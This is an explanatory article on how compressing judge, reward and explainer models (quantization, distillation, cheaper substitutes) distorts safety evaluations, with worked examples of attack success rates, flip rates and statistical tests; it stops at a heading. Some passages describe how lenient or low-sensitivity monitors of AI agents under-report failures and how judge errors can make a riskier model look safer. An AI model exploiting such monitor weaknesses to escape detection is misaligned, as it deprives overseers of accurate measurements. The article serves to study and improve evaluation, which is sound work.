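# How compressing judge and explainer models distorts safety measurements

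## Models that measure other models, and how they are made cheaper

Safety tests of language models produce far more text than people can read. A developer who wants to know how often a chat model helps with harmful requests may collect hundreds of thousands of replies, and each needs a label. Since about 2023, another language model has usually done the labelling. Developers also use models to score answers during training, and interpretability researchers use them to describe in words what the parts inside a model respond to. In all these cases, a published figure depends on both the model under test, called the subject model, and the model that measures it.

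Using one model to measure another costs money, so evaluators look for cheaper ways to do it. Some store the measuring model in fewer bits (quantization), some train a small model to imitate it (distillation), and some use a smaller model instead (substitution). Compression, in the broad sense, covers all three.

### Judges, reward models, explainers and scorers

A judge is a language model plus a prompt with instructions for grading another model's output. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) treats each combination of model and prompt as a separate judge, which is useful because changing the prompt can affect the verdicts as much as changing the model can.

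Suppose someone asks a chat model how to break into a neighbour's wireless network, and the reply opens with a refusal but then lists the steps anyway. The judge receives both the request and the reply and outputs "harmful" or "safe", often with a short reason. Some judges output a number instead, and the evaluator picks a cut-off. The baseline judge in *CourtGuard* (2026), a framework for safety classification, rates each exchange from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as a successful attack. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that end in a "harmful" verdict. It is the main figure usually reported in work on jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safety training.

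A safety classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a judge trained only to label text as safe or unsafe. These classifiers cost less to run than a large general model, but *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) warns that they may misjudge replies like the one in the example, which combines a refusal with unsafe help.

A reward model scores an answer's quality or safety with a single number. Developers use these scores to choose the best of several answers or to steer training towards higher-scoring ones. Suppose a user writes that he has stopped taking his heart medication and feels fine. One reply congratulates him and another suggests that he call his doctor today. If the reward model gives the first reply 1.3 and the second 1.6, the second ranks higher by a margin of 0.3. The scores mean little on their own, because developers use them only to see which answer ranks higher. A compressed copy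 of the reward model that gives the replies 1.5 and 1.4 has changed each score by only 0.2 but reversed their order. Changes of that size would not reverse the order of a pair with a margin of 5.

Explainers and scorers belong to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers break a model's internal activity into features, each active on only some inputs. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the activity from a few active units at a time. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) presents a pipeline that describes such features without human help. For each feature, the explainer received 40 snippets on which the feature was active, each 32 tokens (word pieces) long, with the active tokens marked. One feature was active on phrases like "want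 to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the explainer described it as words for movement or change, often a return or reversal.

The scorer then tests the description. In the simplest test, called detection, it gets the description and five unmarked snippets in mixed order, and outputs a 1 for each snippet where it predicts the feature is active and a 0 for the others. A snippet about frozen pizzas should get a 0. The description's score is the share of correct predictions, and random descriptions had a median score of 0.51, about what guessing gives. Measured interpretability therefore depends on both models, because a low score can mean that the explainer wrote a bad description or that the scorer failed to apply a good one.

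### Quantization

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits. Quantization to 4 bits replaces each weight with a nearby value from a list of 16, the most that four bits can represent.

Suppose we compress four weights, 0.70, 0.23, −0.48 and 0.04, with a simple 4-bit scheme that uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7. The largest weight, 0.70, maps to 7, so each step is worth 0.1. 0.23 divided by 0.1 is 2.3, which rounds to 2, so 0.23 becomes 0.2. Likewise, −0.48 becomes −0.5 and 0.04 becomes 0.

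The model multiplies each of these weights by an input and adds up the results. If all four inputs are 1, the original weights give 0.49 and the rounded ones give 0.40. If the last input is −1 instead, the original weights give 0.41 and the rounded ones still give 0.40. Rounding changes the first result by 0.09 and the second by 0.01. Quantization error therefore varies from text to text, and an evaluator cannot remove it by subtracting a constant from every score.

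A single large weight makes the rounding coarser for the whole group. If the group included a weight of 2.1, the step would grow to 0.3, and 0.23 would round to 0.3. Practical schemes therefore divide the weights into small blocks and give each block its own step.

The common 4-bit schemes differ in how they choose the values:

- Round-to-nearest is the procedure above.
- NF4 also rounds to the nearest value, but spaces its 16 values unevenly, closer together near zero, where most weights lie.
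- GPTQ rounds a layer's weights a few at a time and adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to make up for the error so far.
- AWQ finds the weights that multiply the largest inputs and rescales them before rounding, so that they lose less.

GPTQ and AWQ both need a sample of text, the calibration data, to work out which errors matter. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, notes that developers choose this text to preserve general capability and that it carries no signal about bias. Ferrara was writing about chat models, but the point seems to apply to judges too. Calibration text taken from ordinary web pages will contain few borderline harmful replies, which are where a judge's precision matters most.

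A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits, plus a little for the step sizes. The 4-bit copy fits on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor, with room left for the text it has to process.

### Distillation and substitution

To distil a judge, a developer collects a large set of texts, runs the large judge on them, and trains a small model to reproduce the outputs. The large judge's label counts as the right answer, even if a person would have disagreed. Sometimes the small model also learns from the large judge's probabilities, which distinguish a reply rated 55% likely to be harmful from one rated 99% likely, a difference that labels alone don't record.

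The small model's training data usually contain no human verdicts and none of the reasoning behind the large judge's labels. They also lack any type of attack the developer did not think to collect. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained small safety classifiers on the majority vote of seven larger judges, some of which ran on cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini. A distilled judge that agrees with its teacher 99% of the time has also copied most of the teacher's mistakes, so high agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

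Substitution uses a different, cheaper model instead of compressing the original. AI companies sell several models under one family name, and labels such as "mini", "Flash", "Haiku" or "Luna" mark the fast, cheap ones. Each of these has its own weights, usually fewer than the larger model has. The company may have distilled it from the larger model or trained it separately, and often does not publish which. A quantized judge is the original model with some rounding error, whereas a "mini" judge is a different model and may not make the same mistakes as the larger one, despite the shared family name.

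### Why evaluators compress

The main reason to make judges cheaper is the number of verdicts needed. Jeon and colleagues started with 9,968 prompts, put them to 16 subject models using several attack methods, and got 563,216 replies. With seven judges for each reply, that makes nearly four million verdicts.

The price gap within a model family is another reason to use a cheaper model. The table compares the prices of an expensive model and a cheap one from the same company, in dollars per million input and output tokens. The figures come from Anthropic's *Pricing* page and an older Anthropic price list, OpenAI's price list for the GPT-6 generation, and Google Cloud. Google's cheap model is from an earlier generation than its expensive one.

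| Company | Expensive model | Cheap model | Gap on input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, older list | Claude Opus 4.1: $15 / $75 | Claude Haiku 4.5: $1 / $5 | 15-fold |
| Anthropic, late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2: $8 / $40 | Claude Haiku 5.5: $0.10 / $0.50 | 80-fold |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra: $10 / $50 | GPT-6 Luna: $0.10 / $0.50 | 100-fold |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon: $4 / $20 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite: $0.30 / $2.50 | 13-fold |

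The Haiku price applies to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, far more than a judge normally needs, and Anthropic markets the model for high-volume tasks such as classification. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, listed at $8 and $40 on its *Flagship models* price list. This narrows OpenAI's price gap a little.

If one verdict takes roughly 1,000 tokens of input and 100 of output, it would cost 1.2 cents with Claude Fable 5.2, and four million verdicts would cost about $48,000. The same four million would cost about $600 with Claude Haiku 5.5. Either model would cost more if it reasoned at length before each verdict.

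Interpretability has the same problem on a larger scale, because one sparse autoencoder can contain more than 100,000 features and researchers train a separate one for each of many layers. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, estimated that describing 1.5 million features of the small model GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 and $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost around $200,000. Testing the descriptions costs extra. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of detection at $588 per 100,000 features with the 70-billion-weight Llama and about $5,500 with Claude.

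Many evaluators have reasons besides money to run the judge on their own machines. *CourtGuard* built its comparison judges on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which anyone can download, so that the results would be reproducible and unaffected by changes a company might make to a hosted model. Some methods also need data that companies do not provide. Paulo and colleagues note that one version of an older scoring test requires the probabilities of the prompt's tokens, which the providers of the best closed models do not return. But an evaluator who runs a 70-billion-weight judge locally has to find the hardware for it, and using a 4-bit copy is the obvious way to cut the hardware cost by half or more.

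### Small and quantized judges in use

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a stress test of safety judges, used four inexpensive models for its main experiments: GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The stated reason was that such models match what developers deploy to check AI agents, where limits on speed and volume make the largest models impractical. (DeepSeek-V3.2 has hundreds of billions of weights, so "small" in this setting partly means cheap.)

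Some judges and explainers are also quantized, which readers can easily miss. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) studies how 4-bit storage affects subject models. It lists among its limitations that its main judge is itself a 4-bit model and that its second judge is quantized too. The main judge also under-counted harm wherever it could be checked against human labels. In interpretability, EleutherAI's software library Delphi uses a 4-bit AWQ version of Llama 3.1 70B as its default explainer, according to its documentation, *Automated Interpretability*.

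*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance drops about 5- to 10-fold a year, and in September 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the annual drop at 13-fold. At that rate, a judge that was expensive last year soon becomes affordable, which might make compressing it unnecessary.

But cheap models have been getting cheaper too, and lately faster than the expensive ones. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80% and that of the mid-range Terra by 20%, as Axios reported in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5.6 API pricing changes*, lists the old and new rates. Before the cuts, input to the top model, Sol, cost five times as much as input to Luna. By late August, with Sol on a promotional price, it cost 20 times as much. Anthropic's gap grew from 15-fold to 80-fold between its two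 price lists. Choosing a small judge therefore saves proportionally more money than it did before, which gives people more reason to use one.

The absolute cost can still be small. The stress test of safety judges ran its largest set of 500 items through the judge eight times each, or 4,000 calls. On the assumptions above, those calls would cost about $48 with Claude Fable 5.2. Cost is hardly an obstacle any more for an academic study of that size, and the paper gives a better reason for testing cheap judges, which is that developers deploy them. Cost still matters for evaluations with millions of verdicts and for judges that check every reply of a live product. There is little direct evidence on how habits have changed, but evaluators probably spend much of the saving on more verdicts rather than better ones.

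### When a cheaper instrument matters

A compressed judge can still be accurate enough for many purposes, like a bathroom scale that is off by a kilogram. The important questions are when using a compressed model changes the conclusion of a safety study, and whether anyone would notice.

A quantized judge can change individual verdicts without changing the attack success rate. If it flips 40 verdicts out of 1,000, churn is 4%, but the rate stays the same as long as 20 flips go each way. Rates can also change without changing how the subject models rank. A judge that misses a tenth of the harmful replies from every subject model produces rates that are all too low, but the ranking is still correct. However, a modest error that falls mostly on one subject model can rank the wrong model first.

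Ferrara's study of compressed chat models illustrates how much a finding can depend on the choice of judge. He gave several open-weight models open-ended questions at different levels of quantization, and an independent judge model found stereotypes in 24 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on the level. It was less certain whether more compression made the models more biased. Because he had scores from more than one judge, he could see that the answer depended on which one he used.

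## How a judge's errors change a safety conclusion

A safety judge can miss a harmful reply or flag a safe one. Sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that the judge labels harmful, and specificity is the share of safe replies that it labels safe. Both are calculated by taking the verdicts of careful human labellers as the truth.

If a subject model gives a harmful reply to a share p of the prompts, the judge's reported rate is made up of the harmful replies it catches and the safe replies it flags:

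observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula to show that the raw score of an imperfect judge is generally biased. (With enough human labels, an evaluator can also run it backwards to estimate the true rate.)

### When the judge errs equally on every model

In a hypothetical test, two subject models, A and B, each answer 1,000 harmful requests. A gives 200 harmful replies (20%) and B gives 100 (10%). A small judge has a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.95 on both. For A, it catches 150 of the 200 harmful replies and flags 40 of the 800 safe ones, so it reports 19%. For B, it catches 75 harmful replies and flags 45 safe ones, so it reports 12%.

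B still comes out safer, but the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 7. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a judge has the same error rates on both models, the gap is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This factor, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that guesses, and 0.70 here.

Statisticians call such errors non-differential because their rates are the same in both groups. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, points out that these errors shrink the measured gap, which makes it too easy to conclude that two groups differ by less than some limit. A developer who tolerates a rise of up to 8 points in the attack success rate would accept a switch from B to A, although the true rise is 10 points.

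The same judge reports too little harm for A and too much for B. Lee and colleagues derive the harm rate at which false positives and false negatives cancel, which is 16.7% for this judge. The judge overstates harm rates below 16.7% and understates those above it.

Suppose the judge is a compressed copy of a full-precision model that had a sensitivity of 0.90 and the same specificity. The original would have reported 22% for A and 13.5% for B. Compression doesn't change the ranking here, but it can change conclusions that depend on the scores themselves. If the developer releases only models that score below 20%, A fails with the original judge and passes with the copy. And if the developer tested last year's model with the original and this year's with the copy, and both had a true rate of 20%, this year's model would appear to have improved by 3 points.

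A judge that estimates the violation rate more accurately can still be worse at comparing models. Collot and colleagues describe two judges for safety violations, tested on 1,000 replies of which 8.3% were violations. The first had a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, and the second 0.57 and 0.92. By the formula, the first would flag about 20% of replies and the second about 12%, which is closer to the true 8.3%. But the first preserves 61% of any gap between two models and the second only 49%, which is why Collot and colleagues prefer the first. However, the first judge also flags more replies, which makes its rates noisier, so the two are almost equally good at detecting a small gap with a fixed number of replies.

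### Rare harm and repeated attempts

False alarms matter most when harm is rare. If a well-defended model gives harmful replies to 0.5% of prompts, the small judge in the example flags 5.4% of replies as harmful, and more than nine in ten of those flags are wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that as harm gets rarer, the relative error from false alarms grows in proportion, while the relative error from missed harm stays about the same.

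Low sensitivity causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a judge that monitors AI agents handling transactions and estimates its sensitivity at around 0.2. When that judge reports a 0% failure rate, a reader can't put any upper limit on the true rate without human labels. If compression makes a judge more lenient, the measured failure rate falls, which looks like a safety improvement.

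Some attacks also multiply false alarms. In a Best-of-N attack, the attacker samples many replies to the same request and counts a success if the judge flags any of them. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 safe replies is 18% at a specificity of 0.99 and 33% at 0.98. So a compressed judge that loses one point of specificity could add 15 points to the attack's reported success rate, while hardly affecting the rate for a single-attempt attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which checked safety judges against 6,642 human labels, found this kind of inflation in practice. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest once the researchers discounted the judge's false alarms.

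### Differential error

So far the judge has had the same error rates on both subject models. If its sensitivity is instead 0.40 on A and 0.90 on B, with specificity still 0.95, it catches 80 of A's 200 harmful replies and 90 of B's 100. With false alarms added, it reports a harmful rate of 12% for A and 13.5% for B, so A looks safer even though it is more dangerous. This is an example of differential error, in which the judge's error rate depends on which subject model wrote the text.

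When the true rates are this far apart, the judge's sensitivity must differ greatly between the two models to reverse their order. If sensitivity is 0.90 on B, it has to be below about 0.48 on A. But if A's true rate were 11% instead of 20%, a sensitivity of 0.82 on A would be enough. A smaller difference in specificity can reverse the order, because most replies are safe. In the original example, where sensitivity is 0.75 on both models, lowering the specificity on B from 0.95 to 0.87 is enough.

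*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) documents a case in which a judge's errors reversed the ranking of two models. The case involved grading exam answers rather than safety testing, and compression played no part in it. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice biology questions, and the judge, Mistral Large, saw their reasoning with the final answer removed. Gemma was right on 76.6% of the questions and Qwen on 71.8%, but the judge put Gemma at 69.9% and Qwen at 82.6%, turning Gemma's true lead of 4.8 points into a deficit of 12.7. The judge marked 75% of Gemma's correct answers as correct, compared with 99% of Qwen's. More questions would not have fixed this, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference already lay entirely on the wrong side of zero.

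A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, made nearly the same mistake and put Gemma 3 behind by 11.5 points. This counts against the idea that judges favour models from their own family. Both judges marked the same share of Gemma 3's correct answers as correct, so the cause is probably how Gemma 3 writes out its reasoning.

Fiedler's results on law questions show that a judge can get the gap between two models right by luck. Mistral Large reported about 70% accuracy for both models when the true figures were 33% and 31%, but it put the gap at 2.5 points, almost exactly the true 2.6. A judge this inaccurate should have shrunk the gap to less than half a point. The rest came only from a small difference in the judge's error rates between the two models, which happened to be in the right direction.

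For safety judges, the evidence is less direct. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge's accuracy on replies to plain harmful requests ranged from 45% when Llama-3.1-8B wrote them to 58% when a 27-billion-weight Gemma did. The researchers labelled only replies that another judge had flagged, and they balanced harmful and harmless ones, so these figures are not overall error rates. They do suggest that how hard a reply is to judge depends on which model wrote it.

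Several habits of a subject model could produce differential error:

- **Disclaimers.** One model may wrap harmful instructions in warnings while another gives them plainly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.
- **Length.** A small judge may overlook one harmful paragraph in a long reply, which would favour wordy models.
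- **Family style.** Collot and colleagues list a preference for related models among the threats to their own method, which assumes equal error rates. A judge distilled on replies from a few models may also do worse on the style of others.

Compression could create differential error even if the rounding error is unrelated to the subject model. Suppose the original judge flags 100 harmful replies from each of two models. For the first model, 90 are blatant and 10 are hedged, while for the second, 40 are blatant and 60 are hedged. If the hedged replies only just pass the judge's cut-off and rounding pushes a third of them below it, the first model loses about 3 harmful verdicts and the second loses 20. These numbers are only illustrative, but this seems the most likely way for quantization to change a ranking.

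### Churn and accuracy

Comparing a judge with its compressed copy involves two quantities that people often confuse: the gross change, or churn, and the net change that remains after flips in opposite directions cancel. A table of which judge was right shows both. These are invented counts for 1,000 replies with human labels:

| | Copy right | Copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 820 | 60 |
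| **Original wrong** | 60 | 60 |

The original judge and its copy are each right on 880 of 1,000 replies, so both have an accuracy of 88%. But the copy gets 60 replies wrong that the original got right, and gets another 60 right that the original got wrong. Because there are only two possible verdicts, these 120 replies are the only ones whose verdicts changed, so churn is 12% even though accuracy is unchanged.

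*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tested six quantization schemes for chat models on seven question-answering benchmarks. Accuracy changed by 0 to 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly balance, which is odd because a model has more right answers to lose and a changed wrong answer can still be wrong. Dutta and colleagues' explanation is that models were less sure of their wrong answers, so rounding changed those more often. In a 4-bit Llama 2 70B, 5.0% of the right answers on one benchmark changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones.

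When a judge is accurate, changes in the two directions may not cancel out. If a judge is right 90% of the time, its wrong verdicts have to flip nine times as often as its right ones for its accuracy to stay the same. At the rates just quoted, 45 of every 1,000 verdicts would change from right to wrong, and 13 from wrong to right.

In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) calculate how much two models with equal accuracy can differ. If each is right on 60% of the questions, the share that both get right can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Churn, the share that only one of them gets right, can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 80%. The maximum falls as accuracy rises, to 24% for two judges at 88% accuracy and 10% for two at 95%.

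They then measured the overlap for four small models at 8 to 2 bits per weight. The most striking case is Vicuna-7B on Winogrande, a test in which the model works out what a pronoun refers to. Its accuracy was 52% before and after 6-bit quantization, but both versions were right on only 29.4% of the questions. That implies about 45% of the answers switched between right and wrong.

This result is probably a poor guide to what quantization does to a judge. Winogrande offers two options, so Vicuna's 52% accuracy was barely better than guessing, and nearly every answer must have had a tiny margin. Much of the change across the study also appeared at 8 bits, where other work finds little change. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 74% to 63% on a science test at 8 bits and stayed near 62% down to 4 bits. This suggests that the original and quantized copies ran under somewhat different test conditions. Rababah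 and colleagues also quote a "flip rate" of 31.8% for their best case, but that figure includes questions that both versions got wrong. Their mathematical result doesn't depend on any of this.

### McNemar's test and Cohen's kappa

To check whether a net change is more than chance, statisticians use a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It compares the two off-diagonal cells, b and c, and ignores the replies that both judges got right or both got wrong. If the copy is no better or worse, each flip is equally likely to go either way, so b and c should be about equal. The test computes (b − c)² / (b + c), and a value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If 40 flips split 20 to 20, the result is 0. If they split 27 to 13, it is 4.9, which is evidence of a real shift.

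Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this test to compressed models in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. They point out that comparing two accuracy figures as if they came from separate samples discards information, because both models answered the same questions. For typical compressed models, this mistake makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is. With the paired test and about 20,000 questions, they could detect an accuracy loss of 0.3 points.

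In the invented counts above, b and c are both 60, so the test finds no change in the safety judge's accuracy. But suppose the copy's 60 new errors were all harmful replies that it called safe, and its 60 new correct verdicts were all safe replies that the original had called harmful. Then all 120 verdicts flipped from "harmful" to "safe", and the reported attack success rate fell by 12 points. An evaluator who cares about that rate should therefore fill the table with flips counted by verdict ("harmful" to "safe" against "safe" to "harmful"), which also requires no human labels.

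Cohen's kappa measures how much more two judges agree than they would by chance. It is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement), where the expected agreement is what two unrelated judges with the same overall rates would reach. Vicuna's two versions had a kappa of about 0.1 on Winogrande, so they agreed only slightly more than they would by chance.

Kappa is most useful when harmful verdicts are rare. If a judge and its compressed copy each flag half of all replies and disagree on 4%, kappa is 0.92. If each flags only 5% and they still disagree on 4%, kappa falls to 0.58, because the copy marks as safe 40% of the replies the original flagged as harmful. Collot and colleagues object that kappa depends on how common harm is, and that agreement is the wrong goal when the truth is known. That is a good reason not to choose a judge by kappa, but agreement is the right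 measure for checking whether a copy behaves like its original. Reporting churn alongside kappa addresses most of the objection.

### Why neither churn nor accuracy settles the question

Dutta and colleagues propose flips as a measure of how far a compressed model has moved from its original, though they call flips "only a warning". Kübler and colleagues found that flips also happen without compression. Rerunning the same 8-billion-weight Llama model flipped 1.3% of its answers, and changing the hardware or the serving software flipped up to 2.8%. An 8-bit copy flipped 8.7% with no measurable loss of accuracy. Another version, which kept the 16-bit weights but stored the model's running record of the text in 8 bits, had a similar flip rate of 9.0% but lost 0.79 points of accuracy, far more than chance would explain.

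Churn therefore does not show bias. (It still matters where each verdict counts by itself, as in a filter on a live product or a [reward model choosing between two answers].)

Unchanged accuracy does not rule out bias either. With the small judge, the attack success rate was 19% for A and 12% for B. Suppose a compressed copy of that judge changes 40 of A's verdicts from "harmful" to "safe" and 40 of B's from "safe" to "harmful", and half of the changes for each model are correct. Accuracy stays the same, both overall and on each model, as does the average attack success rate, and churn is only 4%. But A's rate falls to 15% and B's rises to 16%, which reverses their ranking.

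Counting the flips in each direction separately for each subject model would reveal this. A model's rate also cannot move by more percentage points than its churn, the share of its verdicts that flip. If compression flips 1% of the verdicts on each of two models, it can change the gap between them by at most 2 points, which is too little to reverse a lead of 7 points but enough to reverse a lead of 1.

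## Quantized reward models and judges: the same accuracy, different decisions

Developers usually check a quantized reward model by testing whether its accuracy has dropped on a benchmark. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) looked at what that check misses by compressing eight reward models and three language-model judges to 4 bits and comparing each copy's individual decisions with those of its 16-bit original.

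Six of the reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, come from the Skywork family introduced in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). The other two, called GRM, have 2 and 3 billion weights and were trained with a different recipe. The four quantizers were NF4, GPTQ, round-to-nearest and FP4, which stores each weight as a 4-bit floating-point number. Anyone who turns on 4-bit loading in bitsandbytes, a widely used library, gets FP4 rather than NF4 unless they change the default.

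The benchmark was RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer is known to be better, and the reward model is right if it scores that answer higher.

The contrast between stable accuracy and changed decisions was clearest in the 1-billion-weight Llama model quantized with NF4. Its accuracy fell by only 0.03 points, from 88.41% to 88.38%, yet the quantized model reversed 119 decisions (3.99%). Of these, 60 went from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right, so McNemar's test gave no evidence of a change in accuracy (p = 1.00).

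The table gives the results for all six Skywork models with two of the quantizers. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

| Skywork model | 16-bit accuracy | NF4: accuracy change | NF4: churn | Round-to-nearest: accuracy change | Round-to-nearest: churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 87.5% | −2.1 | 6.8% | −5.0 | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 88.4% | −0.03 | 4.0% | −1.5 | 7.0% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 92.1% | −1.0 | 3.6% | −3.3 | 6.2% |
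| Llama 3.2, 3B | 93.2% | −0.9 | 2.4% | −0.3 | 3.0% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 94.9% | −0.4 | 1.2% | −0.6 | 2.3% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 95.1% | −0.2 | 1.2% | −0.7 | 1.6% |

Flips were usually not so evenly balanced. Accuracy fell in all 24 combinations of Skywork model and quantizer, and in 19 of them it fell by more than chance would explain (15 after correcting for multiple tests). An evaluator who ran a paired test on the whole benchmark would therefore usually have noticed a loss. One exception was the 3-billion-weight Llama model quantized with round-to-nearest. Its accuracy fell by a third of a percentage point, which chance could explain, but 3% of its decisions flipped.

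Shewale and colleagues' figures suggest that the choice of model matters more than the choice of quantizer, although they write the opposite. NF4 churn falls almost sixfold from the smallest Skywork model to the largest, while switching quantizers on a single model changes churn by a factor of 2.3 at most. The quantizer is still worth choosing with care, because the more sophisticated method doesn't always do better. GPTQ, for example, does nothing specifically to protect close decisions. On the 1-billion-weight Llama model, it reproduced the tested layers' outputs about three times as precisely as round-to-nearest, but it flipped more decisions (9.2% against 7.0%) and lost more accuracy (4.2 points against 1.5).

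Churn also varied across the benchmark, from low single digits on easy chat questions to 12 to 13% on pairs in which the worse answer was designed to look attractive. RewardBench is fairly easy for current reward models. Churn would probably be higher on its successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), where models score about 20 points lower on average and the smallest Skywork model gets only 61.3%.

### Why close decisions flip

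Let m be the original model's margin, the score of the better answer minus the score of the worse one. Quantization adds a small error to each score, so the quantized model's margin is m + e, where e is the difference between the two errors. Shewale and colleagues treat e as random noise, unrelated to m, that follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ.

If m is 3, the decision flips only when e is below −3. If m is −3, it flips only when e is above 3. The bell curve is symmetric, so the two cases are equally likely, and in general

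P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. To find σ, an evaluator scores the same pairs with both models and takes the standard deviation of the differences between their margins. The formula has no other parameter, and nobody has to fit it to observed flips.

For the 8-billion-weight Skywork model with NF4, σ on RewardBench was 1.00. A pair with a margin of 0.3, like the two replies about heart medication in the first section, then has a 38% chance of flipping, and a pair with a margin of 5 has a chance below one in a million. For the 0.6-billion-weight model with round-to-nearest, σ was 2.31, and the chances are 45% and 1.5%.

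The predicted chance of a flip therefore depends on the ratio |m|/σ, which is the distance between a decision and its reversal, measured in units of noise. At a ratio of 2, that chance is 2.3%. Shewale and colleagues call ratios below 2 the vulnerability window, and 89% to 100% of the observed flips fell inside it, depending on the model and quantizer.

The bell curve matters little for finding the fragile decisions, because any rule that sorts pairs by margin puts them in the same order. On RewardBench, that order places a flipped pair ahead of an unflipped one about 93% of the time. Re-scoring a few hundred examples with the original model worked better than the formula for estimating how many decisions will flip on similar data.

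### Why small reward models are more fragile

With NF4, 24.9% of decisions by the smallest Skywork model (0.6 billion weights) lay inside the window, compared with 7.0% for the largest (8 billion). Lower noise explains only a small part of the difference. On the combined test set, σ was about 30% lower for the large model (0.92 compared with 1.31). But σ as a fraction of the spread of the margins fell from 0.34 to 0.10, which implies that the spread more than doubled. The large model separates good answers from bad ones more clearly, so a rounding error of the same size reverses fewer of its decisions.

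Those shares come from a combined set in which more than half of the comparisons were mathematics problems with wide margins. On RewardBench alone, a larger share of decisions fell inside the window. With FP4, for which only RewardBench data were available, the share was 64% for the smallest model and 15% for the largest.

Small models also gain the least from quantization. A model with 0.6 billion weights needs about 1.2 gigabytes at 16 bits, which fits on almost any graphics processor. In these experiments its 4-bit copy was no faster, and both versions scored about 65 comparisons a second. Quantization makes more sense for the larger models. The 8-billion-weight model at 4 bits uses less memory than the 4-billion-weight model at 16 bits and was about as accurate (94.3 to 95.0%, depending on the quantizer, against 94.9%).

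Evaluators who quantize a judge mostly use much larger models, with around 70 billion weights. The trend suggests churn would be even lower at that size, but the largest model tested had 8 billion.

### Where the noise model fails

The formula predicted too many flips for all 30 combinations of reward model and quantizer. Shewale and colleagues measured σ on half of the RewardBench pairs and predicted the flips on the other half. For the smallest Skywork model with NF4, the predicted flip rate was 11.8% and the observed rate was 7.5%. For the largest, the rates were 2.1% and 1.2%.

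They leave this gap unexplained. It may arise because the errors have heavier tails than a bell curve. A few very large errors would then push up σ, making the formula predict more medium-sized errors than actually occur. For reward models, the formula has so far worked as a cautious upper estimate.

It can't serve that purpose for judges. The three judges were general chat models that read both answers and reply "A" or "B". Their margin is the difference between the scores the model assigns to those two letters, averaged over both orders of the answers to cancel any preference for the first position. The results on RewardBench were:

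| Judge | 16-bit accuracy | Quantizer | Predicted churn | Observed churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.0% | NF4 | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.0% | Round-to-nearest | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.6% | NF4 | 11.2% | 7.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.6% | Round-to-nearest | 13.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.4% | NF4 | 20.1% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.4% | Round-to-nearest | 23.6% | 37.6% |

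The prediction was too low in two of the six cases, and far too low for the 3-billion-weight Qwen judge with round-to-nearest. Judges sometimes flipped at margins of three to five noise units, where the formula predicts almost no flips. The cause is unclear.

The 37.6% figure reflects the judge's weakness more than the effect of quantization. At full precision, this judge was right on only 67% of the pairs, and about 90% of its decisions lay inside the window, so few of its verdicts were firm to begin with. The stronger Qwen judge better indicates what evaluators might see in practice. With round-to-nearest quantization, its accuracy rose by 0.07 points, but 6.4% of its verdicts changed, with 94 becoming wrong and 96 becoming right.

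### When flips do harm

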